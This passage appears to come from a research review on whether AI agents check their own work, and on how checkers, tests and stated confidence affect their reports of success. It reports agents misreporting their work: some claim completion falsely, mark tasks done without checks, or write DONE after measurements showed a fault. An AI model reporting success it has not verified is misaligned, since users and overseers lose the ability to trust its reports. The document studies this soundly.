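The evidence was also unusually clear, since the tool always returned the right value and the model only had to look up one character. The wording of real tool output can be enough to mislead an agent. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) compared 40 tool responses that left out relevant disclosures with 40 versions that included them, and agents overclaimed much less with the fuller versions in all but one family of cases. Readily following new information can also lead agents into error. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) found that agents adopted corrupted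 tool results in place of answers they got right without tools.

### Self-correction without outside evidence

Bronder's empty replies relate to earlier research on self-correction, in which a model reviews and revises its own answer. Huang and colleagues (2023) reported that language models often fail to improve on reasoning tasks when they revise their answers without outside feedback. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) separates that setting from revision guided by search results, code execution or people, because success with outside help does not show that a model can find its own mistakes. Tyen and colleagues (2024), whom Bronder cites, concluded that models could not find reasoning errors but could correct them when told where the errors were. If so, a checker helps mainly by locating the error.

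Those results come from older models, and later work has qualified them. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* argues that the effect depends on the task. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) describes methods that train models to correct themselves, including SCoRe, which uses reinforcement learning over several turns. The failures of 2023 were therefore not a fixed limit on what language models can learn.

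Greater capability does not necessarily solve the problem. Li (2026), as summarised in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), found that weaker models corrected a larger share of their own errors than stronger models did, and attributed this to the stronger models' errors being deeper. Stronger models make fewer simple mistakes, so their remaining mistakes are harder to notice without outside evidence.

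Bronder also discusses an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2026) that changed only who appeared to have made an erroneous claim. The models flagged the error more often when it seemed to come from someone else, but their final answers did not become significantly more accurate. Bronder instead kept the sender fixed and changed the content, and the answers changed.

Bronder's empty tool result resembles the prompts used in self-correction studies, but it lacked their request that the model review its answer. A direct challenge might have changed some of the 33 claims, but it might also have undermined correct answers. He tested neither possibility.

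### Why an agent skips a check

How often agents skip checks depends on what counts as a check. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* that command-line agents started some check after 99.5% of their first complete solutions. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Claude Code and Codex CLI ran the test suite before the final message in all 288 steps. The study still confirmed 13 false successes across its four agents.

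*Soei* (2026), which examined records of day-to-day use, found a different pattern. About one in four interactions that changed code ended without any independent check after the last edit. The agents also marked 322 to-do items as completed after editing, 57.8% of them without a check between the edit and the mark. These figures come from an automatic classifier, which the researchers audited. The classifier did not count only formal tests as checks. Formal tests made up just 4.5% of the checks, and more often the agents ran whatever they had changed.

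Part of the difference is timing, because an agent can test its work and then keep editing. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined agents' failed submissions of engineering simulations. In 15 of them (6.0%), the agent changed the code after testing it and submitted the new version unchecked. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, passed its tests on a model of how a material deforms permanently under load, then rewrote the step that updates the deformation. A study that records only whether the agent ran a test would count this submission as checked.

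Agents can also ignore a useful tool. In *AuditBench* (2026), agents investigated other models for hidden behaviours. In two thirds of the runs that offered a text-completion tool, the agent never called it. The tool reliably exposed one group of behaviours when software generated its inputs, but agents left to use it on their own found those behaviours in only about 15% of runs.

Each check takes time and adds text to the prompt, which is an obvious reason to skip it. But Bronder's query was short, and Qwen had no other use for it. A proper test would vary the time and text a check requires while holding the rest of the task fixed, which none of these studies did.

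Call budgets sometimes make agents check too little, but they can also lead agents to keep searching until the budget runs out. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) studied agents that judged the usefulness of each search result as they went. Small models without extra guidance stopped and answered on at most 3% of questions after judging five results useless. When the prompt drew attention to a budget, they mostly answered on the last permitted action, doing so in 69–96% of cases on a fact-checking task. They treated the budget as a deadline and still did not act on their own judgments of the evidence. Enforcing a stopping rule raised their scores.

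Qwen made the opposite mistake in Bronder's experiment, but there too it did not act on its stated view of the evidence. In the example with Lucas and Emma, it first wrote in its reasoning that a YES for Emma would create a second qualifier. It then argued that she should not count, because the YES could not be confirmed, and named Lucas, although a single query would have settled the point.

A model may also skip the check because it has already guessed the result. Bronder reviewed 34 reasoning traces that ended in a definite answer and found six in which the model stated the likely outcome of a query it had not made. He does not treat this as statistical evidence, because he did not preserve the script or the row-by-row coding.

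Agents may also skip checks because of early commitment, in which the model settles on an answer and stops looking. Among the studies Bronder describes, Mehta (2026) induced early commitment with a message designed to do so, using filler text of equal length as a comparison. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) measured "premature closure" with questions designed to have no answer. These experiments show that early commitment happens, but not that it caused the skipped checks in Bronder's data.

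*From Evidence to Action* tested agents on more practical tasks. The agents were good at judging a proposed action when the researchers set out the case for them, but worse when they had to investigate and act themselves, often because they acted too soon or left the investigation incomplete.

### Switching the checker on and off

The closest thing to a direct test comes from computer-aided design. *Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G, 2026) had agents write code to build a mechanical part, such as a plate with four holes, from a written specification. Software then measured the finished part exactly and compared it with every requirement. Under each condition, four models attempted 13 tasks three times each, for a total of 156 attempts.

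In one condition the agent wrote its code once, without measurements, and could add the word DONE if it was confident that the part met the specification. In the other conditions, the software ran each version of the code and returned the part's dimensions, volume and cylindrical features. It did not return the target values or a verdict, so the agent still had to compare these measurements with the specification.

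The two conditions with measurements differed in when the agent could claim success. Under the looser rule, it could send new code and DONE together, which ended the task before it saw measurements of that code. Under the stricter rule, the software rejected DONE until the agent had seen measurements of its final code.

| | No measurements | Could claim before seeing them | Had to see them first |
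|---|---|---|---|
| Correct parts | 100 | 100 | 121 |
| Valid but wrong parts reported as done | 22 | 14 | 5 |
| Share of DONE claims that were right | 64.1% | 67.6% | 96.0% |

When the agent could bypass the measurements, the number of correct parts stayed the same and the claims were only slightly more reliable. Rodrigues and colleagues did not test whether the fall from 22 to 14 was statistically significant, and a gap of that size could be due to chance. The clear improvement came when the agent had to see the measurements before making its claim.

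The count of 22 also understates the false reports in the condition without measurements, because it leaves out code that never produced a valid part. The published rates imply that 55 of the 153 DONE claims were wrong, and that the agents reported 55 of their 56 failures as successes. Under the stricter rule, they reported 5 of 35 failures as successes. Repairs reduced the number of failures, but they therefore cannot explain the whole fall in false reports.

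The agents may not have admitted all of the other 30 failures. They had a limited number of turns, and if an agent was still sending new code on the last one, the software recorded no claim. Some false claims may therefore be absent because agents ran out of turns, not because they reported more honestly.

The comparison between the looser and stricter rules has other weaknesses. The fall from 14 to 5 narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.056), and one model, Qwen3.7-max, rose from none to two. The difference in the reliability of DONE claims is far too large to be due to chance. But the researchers ran two of the four models under the looser rule three months after the stricter runs, one of them through a different service. The stricter rule also adds an explicit refusal and another turn. Bronder's empty replies make it less likely that the extra turn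 alone explains the difference, although his task was very different.

The choice of tasks also affects the absolute rates. The specification for an L-shaped bracket can be read in two ways, and it accounts for a large share of the recorded failures. Excluding that task, agents reported 16 valid but wrong parts as done without measurements and 2 under the stricter rule, so the main contrast remains.

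Agents sometimes made a false claim even after seeing the checker's result. DeepSeek-V3.2 built a bushing (a hollow cylinder) with a hole that stopped halfway through. The measurements showed the fault, and the agent wrote in its reply that the hole was only half the required length, but it still ended with DONE.

*Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) compared otherwise identical tasks with and without verification. The software was designed to give agents false reports about the outcome of their actions, such as reporting success when the requested change had not happened. With verification, agents also had access to reliable evidence of the actual state. Access to this evidence reduced incorrect final claims by 27.8 percentage points across 144 matched pairs of runs (95% confidence interval 18.1 to 37.5). In a smaller set of 27 pairs, where an action had only partly succeeded, it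 improved the accuracy of final claims by 51.9 percentage points.

The effect varied widely around the average. Incorrect claims fell by 47.9 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 35.4 for Qwen 3.7 Plus, but did not change for GPT-5.6 Sol. Wang found that GPT-5.6 Sol could use the verification evidence, but already reported cautiously enough to avoid these errors without it. A checker does little to make reports more truthful when the agent already avoids claiming success on doubtful evidence.

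Wang injected the faults, so his figures show what verification does when a tool misreports an outcome, not how often this happens in practice. An agent that repeats a false tool report is making an honest mistake, so the experiment tests whether verification corrects errors, not whether it makes agents more candid. Wang does not report how often the agents chose to request the evidence, so the effect of offering a check cannot be separated from the effect of seeing its result.

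Bronder (2026) made a looser comparison in an earlier paper, *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*. He planted colour codes for an item in conversations with Claude Opus 5, some of them false, and then asked the model for the item's code. When the model had a reliable checking tool, it called the tool in all 144 conversations and never adopted a false code in the 96 where he had planted one. In another run on the same day, without the tool, it adopted the false code in 14 of 24 conversations where a retrieved record contained it. The two runs also differed in their instructions and in the wording of the option to abstain, so Bronder does not treat the difference in results as the effect of the tool.

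Giving an agent more evidence may not reduce its unsupported claims. *PRIME* (2026) instructed a Qwen2.5-32B agent to verify, then gave it progressively more information. Its usefulness score rose from 10 to 38, but the rate of unsupported conclusions stayed between 19.9% and 26.7%. With more information, the agent stated a conclusion more often, which gave it more chances to overclaim. Only an enforced filter on what the agent could conclude brought the rate to zero.

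A check that comes after the report can protect the user without changing what the agent claims. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) added a verifier at the end of retail customer-service tasks. False claims of completion got through in 21% of runs, compared with 58% in a minimal set-up. But the agents had falsely claimed completion in 57% of the runs before the verifier rejected any reports.

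## Stated confidence before and after a check

In the computer-aided design experiment, an agent could only write DONE or leave it out. Elsewhere, agents also state how confident they are, so a user can merge a fix reported at 95% and recheck one reported at 60%. A checker could improve these numbers by bringing average stated confidence closer to the actual success rate, or by making the agent more confident in its successes than in its failures. Either can happen without the other, so researchers use several measures.

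### How to score a stated confidence

Suppose an agent attempts *N* tasks. For each task *i*, it states a confidence *p*ᵢ between 0 and 1. The outcome *y*ᵢ is 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails.

**Expected calibration error (ECE)** compares confidence with success in groups. The researcher sorts the tasks into bins by stated confidence, usually ten. In each bin *k*, the share of successes *s*ₖ may differ from the mean confidence *m*ₖ. ECE is the average size of that gap, weighted by the number of tasks *n*ₖ in the bin:

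ECE = Σₖ (*n*ₖ / *N*) · |*s*ₖ − *m*ₖ|

The **Brier score** is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1 / *N*) · Σᵢ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

Lower scores are better on both measures. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that the Brier score also rewards honesty, because an agent worsens its expected score if it states anything other than its true estimate.

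**AUROC**, which Advani applied to suspicion scores, here measures how often a success has a higher stated confidence than a failure. The version in *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) gives half credit for ties, where *p*⁺ is the confidence on a success and *p*⁻ the confidence on a failure:

AUROC = P(*p*⁺ > *p*⁻) + ½ P(*p*⁺ = *p*⁻)

The half credit matters for agents that say 100% nearly every time. Without it, an agent that always gave the same number would score 0 instead of 0.5, the score for guessing.

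**Mean confidence on incorrect predictions (MCIP)** leaves out the successes. If *W* is the set of wrong answers, then

MCIP = (1 / |*W*|) · Σ *p*ᵢ, summed over *W*

An agent that reports 77% confidence on every task but succeeds on 22% of them has a squared error of 0.23² ≈ 0.053 on each success and 0.77² ≈ 0.593 on each failure. Its Brier score is therefore 0.22 × 0.053 + 0.78 × 0.593, or about 0.47. If it reported 22% every time, its Brier score would fall to about 0.17 and its ECE from 0.55 to zero. But its AUROC would still be 0.5, because it would report the same confidence for successes and failures. A user with time to inspect only ten of its hundred reports couldn't use that confidence to choose which ten.

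For any agent that always states the same confidence *m* and succeeds at rate *s*, the Brier score splits into two parts:

Brier = (*m* − *s*)² + *s*(1 − *s*)

The term (*m* − *s*)² comes from overconfidence and disappears once the agent knows its average success rate. The remainder, *s*(1 − *s*), shrinks only if the agent can tell which tasks it is more likely to succeed at. For this reason, *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026) uses the constant forecast as a reference and describes it as trivially reliable but uninformative. Real methods can come close to the constant forecast. In *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) tested a method based on token probabilities that looked well calibrated but was close to chance at ranking successes above failures.

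A high AUROC can also mislead. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) notes that comparing runs from different tasks mixes task difficulty with the quality of the attempts. An agent that states 90% confidence on typing errors and 40% on concurrency bugs may score well without having noticed anything about its own work. The study therefore compares successful and failed attempts at the same task. A checker should help most with that comparison, since it tests the particular attempt.

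### Estimates before, during and after the work

Kaddour and colleagues tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of large software changes that average 107 lines across about four files. Each model attempted the tasks, and separate agents built on the same model then estimated the chance of success. The 77% and 22% in the example come from the most overconfident reviewer.

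Before the work began, the estimating agent saw the task description and could read the repository. During the work, an agent saw the record of the attempt up to the 25%, 50% or 75% mark. Afterwards, an agent saw the proposed patch in place. In a variant of this last review, the agent was told to look for bugs before giving its estimate. Because the agents could only read, the experiment shows how much confidence estimates improve with more information but no checker.

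| Model (success rate) | Estimate | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (35%) | Before the work | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | After the work | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | After, looking for bugs | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | Before the work | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | After the work | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
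| Gemini 3 Pro | After, looking for bugs | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) | Before the work | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | After the work | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | After, looking for bugs | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.64 |

The agents are overconfident in every row. Constant forecasts at the true success rates would have Brier scores of about 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude, better than any in the table, though an agent would have to know its success rate to make such a forecast. Gemini's scores after the work are almost exactly those of an agent that reports 100% confidence on 77 tasks chosen at random and 0% on the other 23, which would have an ECE and a Brier score of 0.65 and an AUROC of 0.5. The real Gemini reviewer did worse than the constant 77% in the worked example because its estimates varied widely without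 tracking success.

Seeing the patch did not reliably improve the ranking. AUROC was lower after the work than before it for all three models, but the differences are too small, given the sample size, to show that seeing a patch makes judgement worse. For Claude, the 95% confidence interval was 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and 0.42 to 0.67 after it.

Kaddour and colleagues suggest that an agent shown a finished patch focuses on how plausible it looks rather than on what makes the task hard. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a browser. The agent that estimated in advance gave a 45% chance of success, because the developer would have to know the exact name of an outside setting. The agent that saw the patch found the logic sound and gave 82%, but the patch failed.

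Confidence estimates fell over the course of an attempt. Claude's average dropped from 58% at the first checkpoint to 17% at the last, and GPT's from 67% to 47%. ECE improved for both, from 0.31 to 0.21 for Claude and from 0.32 to 0.19 for GPT. But Claude's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52 and GPT's stayed at 0.53, so their confidence was no lower on the attempts that would fail. Claude's confidence fell slightly more on successes (46 percentage points) than on failures (38). Gemini's AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, although the model remained the most overconfident of the three.

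Looking for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models. The share of failed patches that a reviewer rated at 70% confidence or more fell from 72% to 45%. In one case, the standard reviewer gave 85% confidence to a one-line fix for a library catalogue that in fact failed. The bug-hunting reviewer traced the code that builds the output, found that the output would still lack the new field, and gave the fix 25%.

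Lower estimates automatically improve calibration when most attempts fail, so Kaddour and colleagues compared how far the estimates fell on good and bad patches. GPT's fell by 0.11 on good patches and 0.12 on bad ones, so the new prompt made it more pessimistic about both. Applying a standard statistical correction to its original estimates calibrated them far better (an ECE of 0.01, against 0.30 with the bug-hunting prompt). Gemini's estimates fell by 0.05 on good patches and 0.18 on bad ones, and Claude's by 0.08 and 0.16. The prompt may have exposed real faults in those two models' patches, but the difference between good and bad patches is not statistically significant for either model. Agents given the bug-hunting prompt also took more steps (23.4 on average, against 12.7), so the extra reading may explain part of any gain.

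Each reviewer was a fresh copy of the model, one that had not written the patch, and an agent reporting on its own work might be even more confident. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) attributes much of the overconfidence to models judging their own answers. Kaddour and colleagues tested this with 25 patches per comparison and found no consistent bias. GPT's stated confidence was 74% for its own patches and 51% for Gemini's, while Gemini's was 72% for its own and 91% for GPT's. Both models rated GPT's patches higher, which is partly warranted because those patches succeed more often.

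### A search tool and a code tool in a small model

Those reviewers could not tell whether the code worked by reading it. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect of tools on a model's stated confidence depends on the kind of tool. In their account, web search makes a model overconfident, while a code interpreter restrains its confidence.

Their pilot study tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, in three set-ups: without tools, with a tool it was prompted to use, and with a tool it had been trained to use through reinforcement learning. The researchers paired a search tool with two sets of factual questions, NQ and HotpotQA, and a code interpreter with mathematics problems from the AIME competitions and MATH-500. To compare confidence on the same questions, they calculated MCIP only on questions that the model got wrong in all three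 set-ups.

| Tool and questions | Accuracy, no tool | Accuracy, prompted | Accuracy, trained | MCIP, no tool | MCIP, prompted | MCIP, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, NQ | 15.5% | 34.3% | 43.1% | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| Search, HotpotQA | 18.7% | 22.4% | 27.4% | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| Code, AIME 2024 | 12.2% | 4.4% | 18.2% | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| Code, AIME 2025 | 15.7% | 5.8% | 19.8% | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
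| Code, MATH-500 | 63.4% | 48.6% | 77.0% | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Confidence in wrong answers rose with search and fell with code on every set of questions. Xuan and colleagues report that the differences between no tool and the trained tool are statistically significant, and they attribute them to the feedback each tool gives. A program crash is a clear sign that something is wrong. A search nearly always returns some text, relevant or not, and the model may treat the search itself as evidence that its answer is right.

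*Beyond Confidence* (2026) found a related effect in the probabilities that search agents assign to their own words. The agents copy much of their text from search results, and copied words get high probabilities. Confidence measured this way therefore reached 82–97% of the highest level on questions with no findable answer. These probabilities are separate from the confidence an agent states, but they too can rise when a search finds nothing useful.

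The pilot does not establish that the kind of tool caused the difference. It paired the search tool only with factual questions and the code tool only with mathematics, so the tool and the subject changed together. The two trained versions also differed in training method. A cleaner test would offer both tools on the same questions.

The code results with prompting are especially hard to interpret. Confidence on wrong answers fell a little, but accuracy fell much more, from 12.2% to 4.4% on AIME 2024 and from 63.4% to 48.6% on MATH-500. The model was evidently struggling to use the tool.

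The published figures allow a rough estimate of overconfidence across all answers. If the model is about as confident on its right answers as on the wrong ones in the table, its overconfidence is MCIP minus accuracy. For the trained versions, this estimate is close to the ECE that Xuan and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper.

| Tool and questions | No tool | Prompted | Trained | Published ECE × 100, trained |
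|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, NQ | 72 points | 56 | 52 | 53 |
| Search, HotpotQA | 67 | 69 | 69 | 70 |
| Code, AIME 2024 | 85 | 87 | 69 | 69 |
| Code, AIME 2025 | 81 | 85 | 68 | 69 |
| Code, MATH-500 | 34 | 43 | 12 | 15 |

On this measure, the contrast between the tools largely disappears. Search reduced overconfidence on NQ, because accuracy rose more than confidence, and prompted use of the code tool increased overconfidence on all three sets of problems. MCIP still measures how sure the agent sounds when it is wrong, which matters to users, but it cannot show whether the agent's confidence matches its success rate.

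Search does not always improve accuracy. In a small trial in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), web search made numerical estimates by Claude Sonnet and Gemini Pro less accurate.

Despite the improvement with code, the trained model still gave its wrong answers to MATH-500 an average confidence of 0.89. Its confidence was no better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones than that of the search agents. AUROC, which measures this ranking, was 0.49 on AIME 2024 and 0.62 on MATH-500 for the trained code agent, and 0.60 on both sets of questions for the trained search agent. Xuan and colleagues did not publish AUROC for the model without tools, so the effect of either tool on ranking is unknown. They later added a training reward for accurate confidence, which lowered ECE with both tools.

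Calling the interpreter a "verification tool" may also overstate its role here. The model used the interpreter to work out answers, and a program that runs without errors can still solve the wrong equation. Using it to substitute an answer back into the original problem would be closer to checking, but the pilot did not separate these uses.

### Larger models with tools

Studies of larger models test parts of the pilot's explanation but do not repeat its comparison. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models, with 27 billion to a trillion parameters, tools for searching and reading web pages. The agents had to state their confidence at every step while answering difficult research questions.

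Halfway through, average confidence was 77% and the success rate was 31%. By the end, average confidence had fallen to 65%, and expected calibration error (ECE) had fallen from 0.46 to 0.34. The agents were still badly overconfident. No confidence bin was underconfident, since the final ECE equals the gap between average confidence and average success.

Ranking improved much more, with mean AUROC at most 0.60 at the halfway point and 0.85 at the end. Compared with its average over the first 70% of the run, final confidence was 15 points higher when the answer was right and 6 points lower when it was wrong. Continued searching therefore did not simply make these models more confident in wrong answers.

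One of their examples suggests why. The agent had to identify a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% as it abandoned several searches. It then rose to 95% after the agent found a candidate, Francis L. Bartels, read about him and looked up his school's former pupils. In those last steps the agent was using search to check a specific answer against the clues in the question, which suggests that how an agent uses a tool may matter more than whether the tool searches or runs code.

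Li and colleagues also tested three of the models on command-line tasks, where an agent can run programs and see the results. If code tools helped agents judge their own success, ranking should be better on these tasks than on the search tasks. It was better halfway through, with AUROC between 0.66 and 0.78, but about the same at the end. GLM-4.7, for example, finished with 0.79 on the command line and 0.78 to 0.93 on the research questions. The researchers attribute the better early ranking to agents changing direction less often when their actions have lasting effects. They did not test whether running programs also helped.

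Other results range from near chance to very good. In *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?*, the stated confidence of a 480-billion-parameter coding agent had an AUROC of 0.57. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, found that agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict better than a baseline that used only the step number. But in one comparison in *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), four newer models reached AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.94 after completing their attempts, with an ECE between 0.09 and 0.14. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found agents overconfident under all three methods it tested, and recommends using their scores only to rank tasks unless the scores are recalibrated.

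*EET* (2026) studied patches for SWE-bench Verified, an easier benchmark than the one Kaddour and colleagues used. Patches with a stated confidence above 90 passed 64–93% of the time, and those below 40 passed 9–14% of the time, depending on the agent and model. The paper calls these scores reasonably well calibrated, although a 64% pass rate is far below what a score above 90 implies. The scores are still clearly useful for ranking patches by how likely they are to pass.

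Differences in difficulty explain some of this disagreement. The agents King and colleagues studied succeeded 73% of the time on a harder selection of SWE-bench Verified problems. An agent that stated 77% confidence on each problem would be overconfident by only four points there, but by 55 points if its success rate were 22%. Claude Opus 4.5 has an ECE of 0.14 on the questions in *ConfidenceBench* (2026), compared with 0.37 when it reviewed its own patches in Kaddour and colleagues' study.

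The same effect complicates claims that calibration is improving. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing. Recent models were noticeably better calibrated. Ranking had generally improved on customer-service tasks but not on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks involving browsing and files, where some of the newest models did worse. If newer agents succeed more often and keep stating high confidence, their ECE will fall even if they are no better at identifying which tasks they failed.

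Faulty benchmarks also distort these scores. When Rabanser and colleagues removed customer-service tasks with errors such as wrong answer keys, calibration improved more than any other aspect of reliability they measured. An agent that states 95% confidence in a correct answer looks overconfident if the answer key marks it wrong.

### What a checker adds

A user with enough past outcomes can correct an agent's average confidence without a checker. The statistical correction for GPT-5.2-Codex did this, and training can have much the same effect. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), training cut an agent's mean confidence from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16, closer to its per-step success rate of 0.057. The paper attributes much of the improvement in ECE and Brier score to the agent learning how rarely it succeeds. AUROC rose by only 0.05 to 0.10.

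Ranking needs evidence about the individual attempt, and a checker can supply it. Suppose that an agent always calls a checker that passes all correct work and detects a fault with probability *d*, as in the first section's model. If the agent knows nothing else and states a higher confidence after a pass than after a fail, then

AUROC = *d* + ½(1 − *d*) = (1 + *d*) / 2

A checker that catches 70% of faults gives an AUROC of 0.85. One that catches 10% gives 0.55, barely better than guessing.

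The experiment by Rodrigues and colleagues shows how large the gain can be. Their agents stated no percentages, but we can count DONE as a confidence of 1 and no DONE as 0. Without measurements, the agents wrote DONE for nearly every part, whether or not it was correct, which gives an AUROC of 0.50. When they had to see the measurements first, they wrote DONE for 120 of 121 correct parts but few of the failures, which gives an AUROC of 0.92. Some agents ran out of turns, so the second figure only partly measures how well they recognised failures.

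An agent can also get some of this benefit by looking at what it has left unchecked. King and colleagues split the claim that a task is complete into smaller claims and had a model estimate the probability of each from the evidence in the transcript. If a repaired function returned the right output but the agent gave up on the test suite because an installation failed, their method marks the missing test as "unverified". It then multiplies the estimates. On three benchmarks, this gave a lower ECE and Brier score than asking for a single number. But multiplying lowers confidence by itself (six claims at 90% give 53%), so part of the improvement in calibration may come from a general drop in confidence, like the one the bug hunt produced in GPT.

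A checker helps an agent rank correct work above faulty work as long as a pass raises its confidence more than a fail does. Stating an accurate confidence level is harder, because it also requires knowing how often the checker passes faulty work. In *Done, But Still Working* (2026), 28% of patches were wrong among those where the agent had run the module or file containing the hidden tests and seen a pass. An agent that reported 100% confidence after each of those passes would have been overconfident by 28 percentage points on average.

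## When the check is wrong, partial or misread

When an agent reports success after a passing test, how much a user should trust the report depends on how often the agent writes broken code and how often that code passes the tests.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose that 60% of an agent's work is correct, and that its tests pass 95% of correct work and 30% of wrong work. With these invented rates, 100 pieces of work divide as follows:

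| | Tests pass | Tests fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct work | 57 | 3 | 60 |
| Wrong work | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 69 | 31 | 100 |

Of the 69 pieces that pass, 57 are correct, so a pass raises the chance of correctness from 60% to about 83%. A fail lowers it to about 10% (3 of 31). If the agent writes "verified" after every pass to mean the work is certainly correct, it is overconfident by 17 percentage points, and 12 of its 69 reports are false successes. The agent still acted in good faith, because it ran the tests, read the result correctly and believed it. If it had written only "the tests pass", all 69 reports would have been true.

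*Odds Law* (2026) states the same calculation in terms of odds, the chance that the work is correct divided by the chance that it is wrong:

odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass | correct) / P(pass | wrong)

Suppose an agent gets 60% of its tasks right, and its tests pass 95% of correct solutions and 30% of incorrect ones. Before testing, the odds that a solution is correct are 60/40, or 1.5. A pass multiplies those odds by 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2, which gives odds of 4.75 and an 83% chance that the solution is correct. The starting odds depend on the agent and the task. If the agent gets only 20% of a harder set of tasks right, a pass from tests with the same pass rates raises the chance to just 44%. A user who has learned to trust a test suite on easy work can therefore trust it too much on hard work.

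A pass is evidence that work is correct only if correct work passes more often than wrong work. Tests that a model writes may not meet this condition, because their expected answers can be wrong. Under the simplified assumptions in *CVeDRL* (2026), a paper on training models to write tests, a pass raises the chance that the work is correct only if *r* > 1/(1 + *k*), where *r* is the share of tests whose expected answer is right and *k* is the tests' average coverage. With coverage of 50%, more than two thirds of the tests must have the right expected answer.

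Checks that cover only part of the work pass many faulty reports, even if they make no mistakes on the part they cover. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) gives the example of a reviewer who examines five of the 40 claims in a document where two are false. If the reviewer picks the five at random, the chance of missing both false claims is (35 × 34)/(40 × 39), or 76%. To get that chance below 5%, the reviewer would have to examine 31 claims.

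### Repeated attempts and repeated checks

Agents rarely stop at the first failing test. Suppose that an agent cannot solve a task at all and makes five independent attempts, each with a 30% chance of a false pass. The chance that at least one attempt passes is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

(The match with the 83% above is a coincidence.) After ten attempts the chance is 97%. Once the test passes, the run ends and the agent reports success.

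Retrying can make a pass less reliable, depending on why the earlier attempts failed. If every attempt at every task has the same 60% chance of being correct, 83% of the passes are right however often the agent retries. Suppose instead that the agent always solves 60 of its 100 tasks and never solves the other 40. With up to five attempts per task, nearly all of the 60 pass, but so do about 33 of the 40, so only 64% of the reported successes are right. A pass on the first attempt still has an 83% chance of being right, but a pass on the second has only a 25% chance, because a task that failed the first time is probably one the agent can't solve. In that case a user needs to know how many attempts the agent made, as well as the final result.

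Real agents fall between these two cases. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a paper on collecting solutions to mathematics problems for training, proves that as more solutions are sampled, the expected rate of false passes among the additional accepted ones rises.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) sampled up to 1,000 solutions per problem from each model on short programming problems. They then ran the solutions that passed the benchmark's original tests on a far larger set of hidden tests. Weaker models had a larger share of their passing solutions fail the hidden tests. Some weak models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited retries. When the researchers subtracted a penalty for each wrong solution that had passed the original tests, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer. For weak models, it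 could be zero if the penalty for a wrong solution was larger than the benefit of a correct one.

Those models are old, and people wrote the tests. The samples were also independent, whereas an agent usually sees the failing output before it tries again. That output can help the agent find the fault, or it can lead the agent to make a change that passes the test without fixing the fault.

Repeating a check on the same work helps less than adding independent checks. If a test suite misses a fault, running it again on the same code will normally miss the fault again. Three independent checks that each pass 30% of wrong work would together pass 2.7% of it. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) makes the more general point that when a verifier's chance of accepting wrong work varies from one piece of work to another, further checks need not reduce the error at a steady rate.

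Agents spend effort on such checks. In *Done, But Still Working*, Qwen3.6-27B ran 18 more commands after its first passing test, mostly further tests, new test scripts and cleanup. In 80–87% of those runs in one of the two harnesses, it then submitted the same patch it had when that test passed.

### Half of the passes were wrong

Luo and colleagues ran ten models as command-line agents on the 89 tasks of TerminalBench 2.1, three times each. The agents started a check after nearly every first complete solution, and the study also measured how useful those checks were.

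Luo and colleagues define a candidate solution as the first complete attempt the agent could have submitted for grading, even if it is wrong. A check is any later action that gets outside evidence of whether the candidate meets a requirement, such as running it, compiling it or inspecting a file. A remark that the work looks right does not count. An agent recovers if a check exposes an error in a wrong candidate and the final solution is correct.

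Three language models marked these points in each transcript. The researchers then replayed the agent's commands in a fresh environment, stopped at the candidate and ran the official grader on it. This let them compare the result of the agent's own check with the official grader's result.

| Measure | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates that were correct | 31.9% | 12.0–49.2% |
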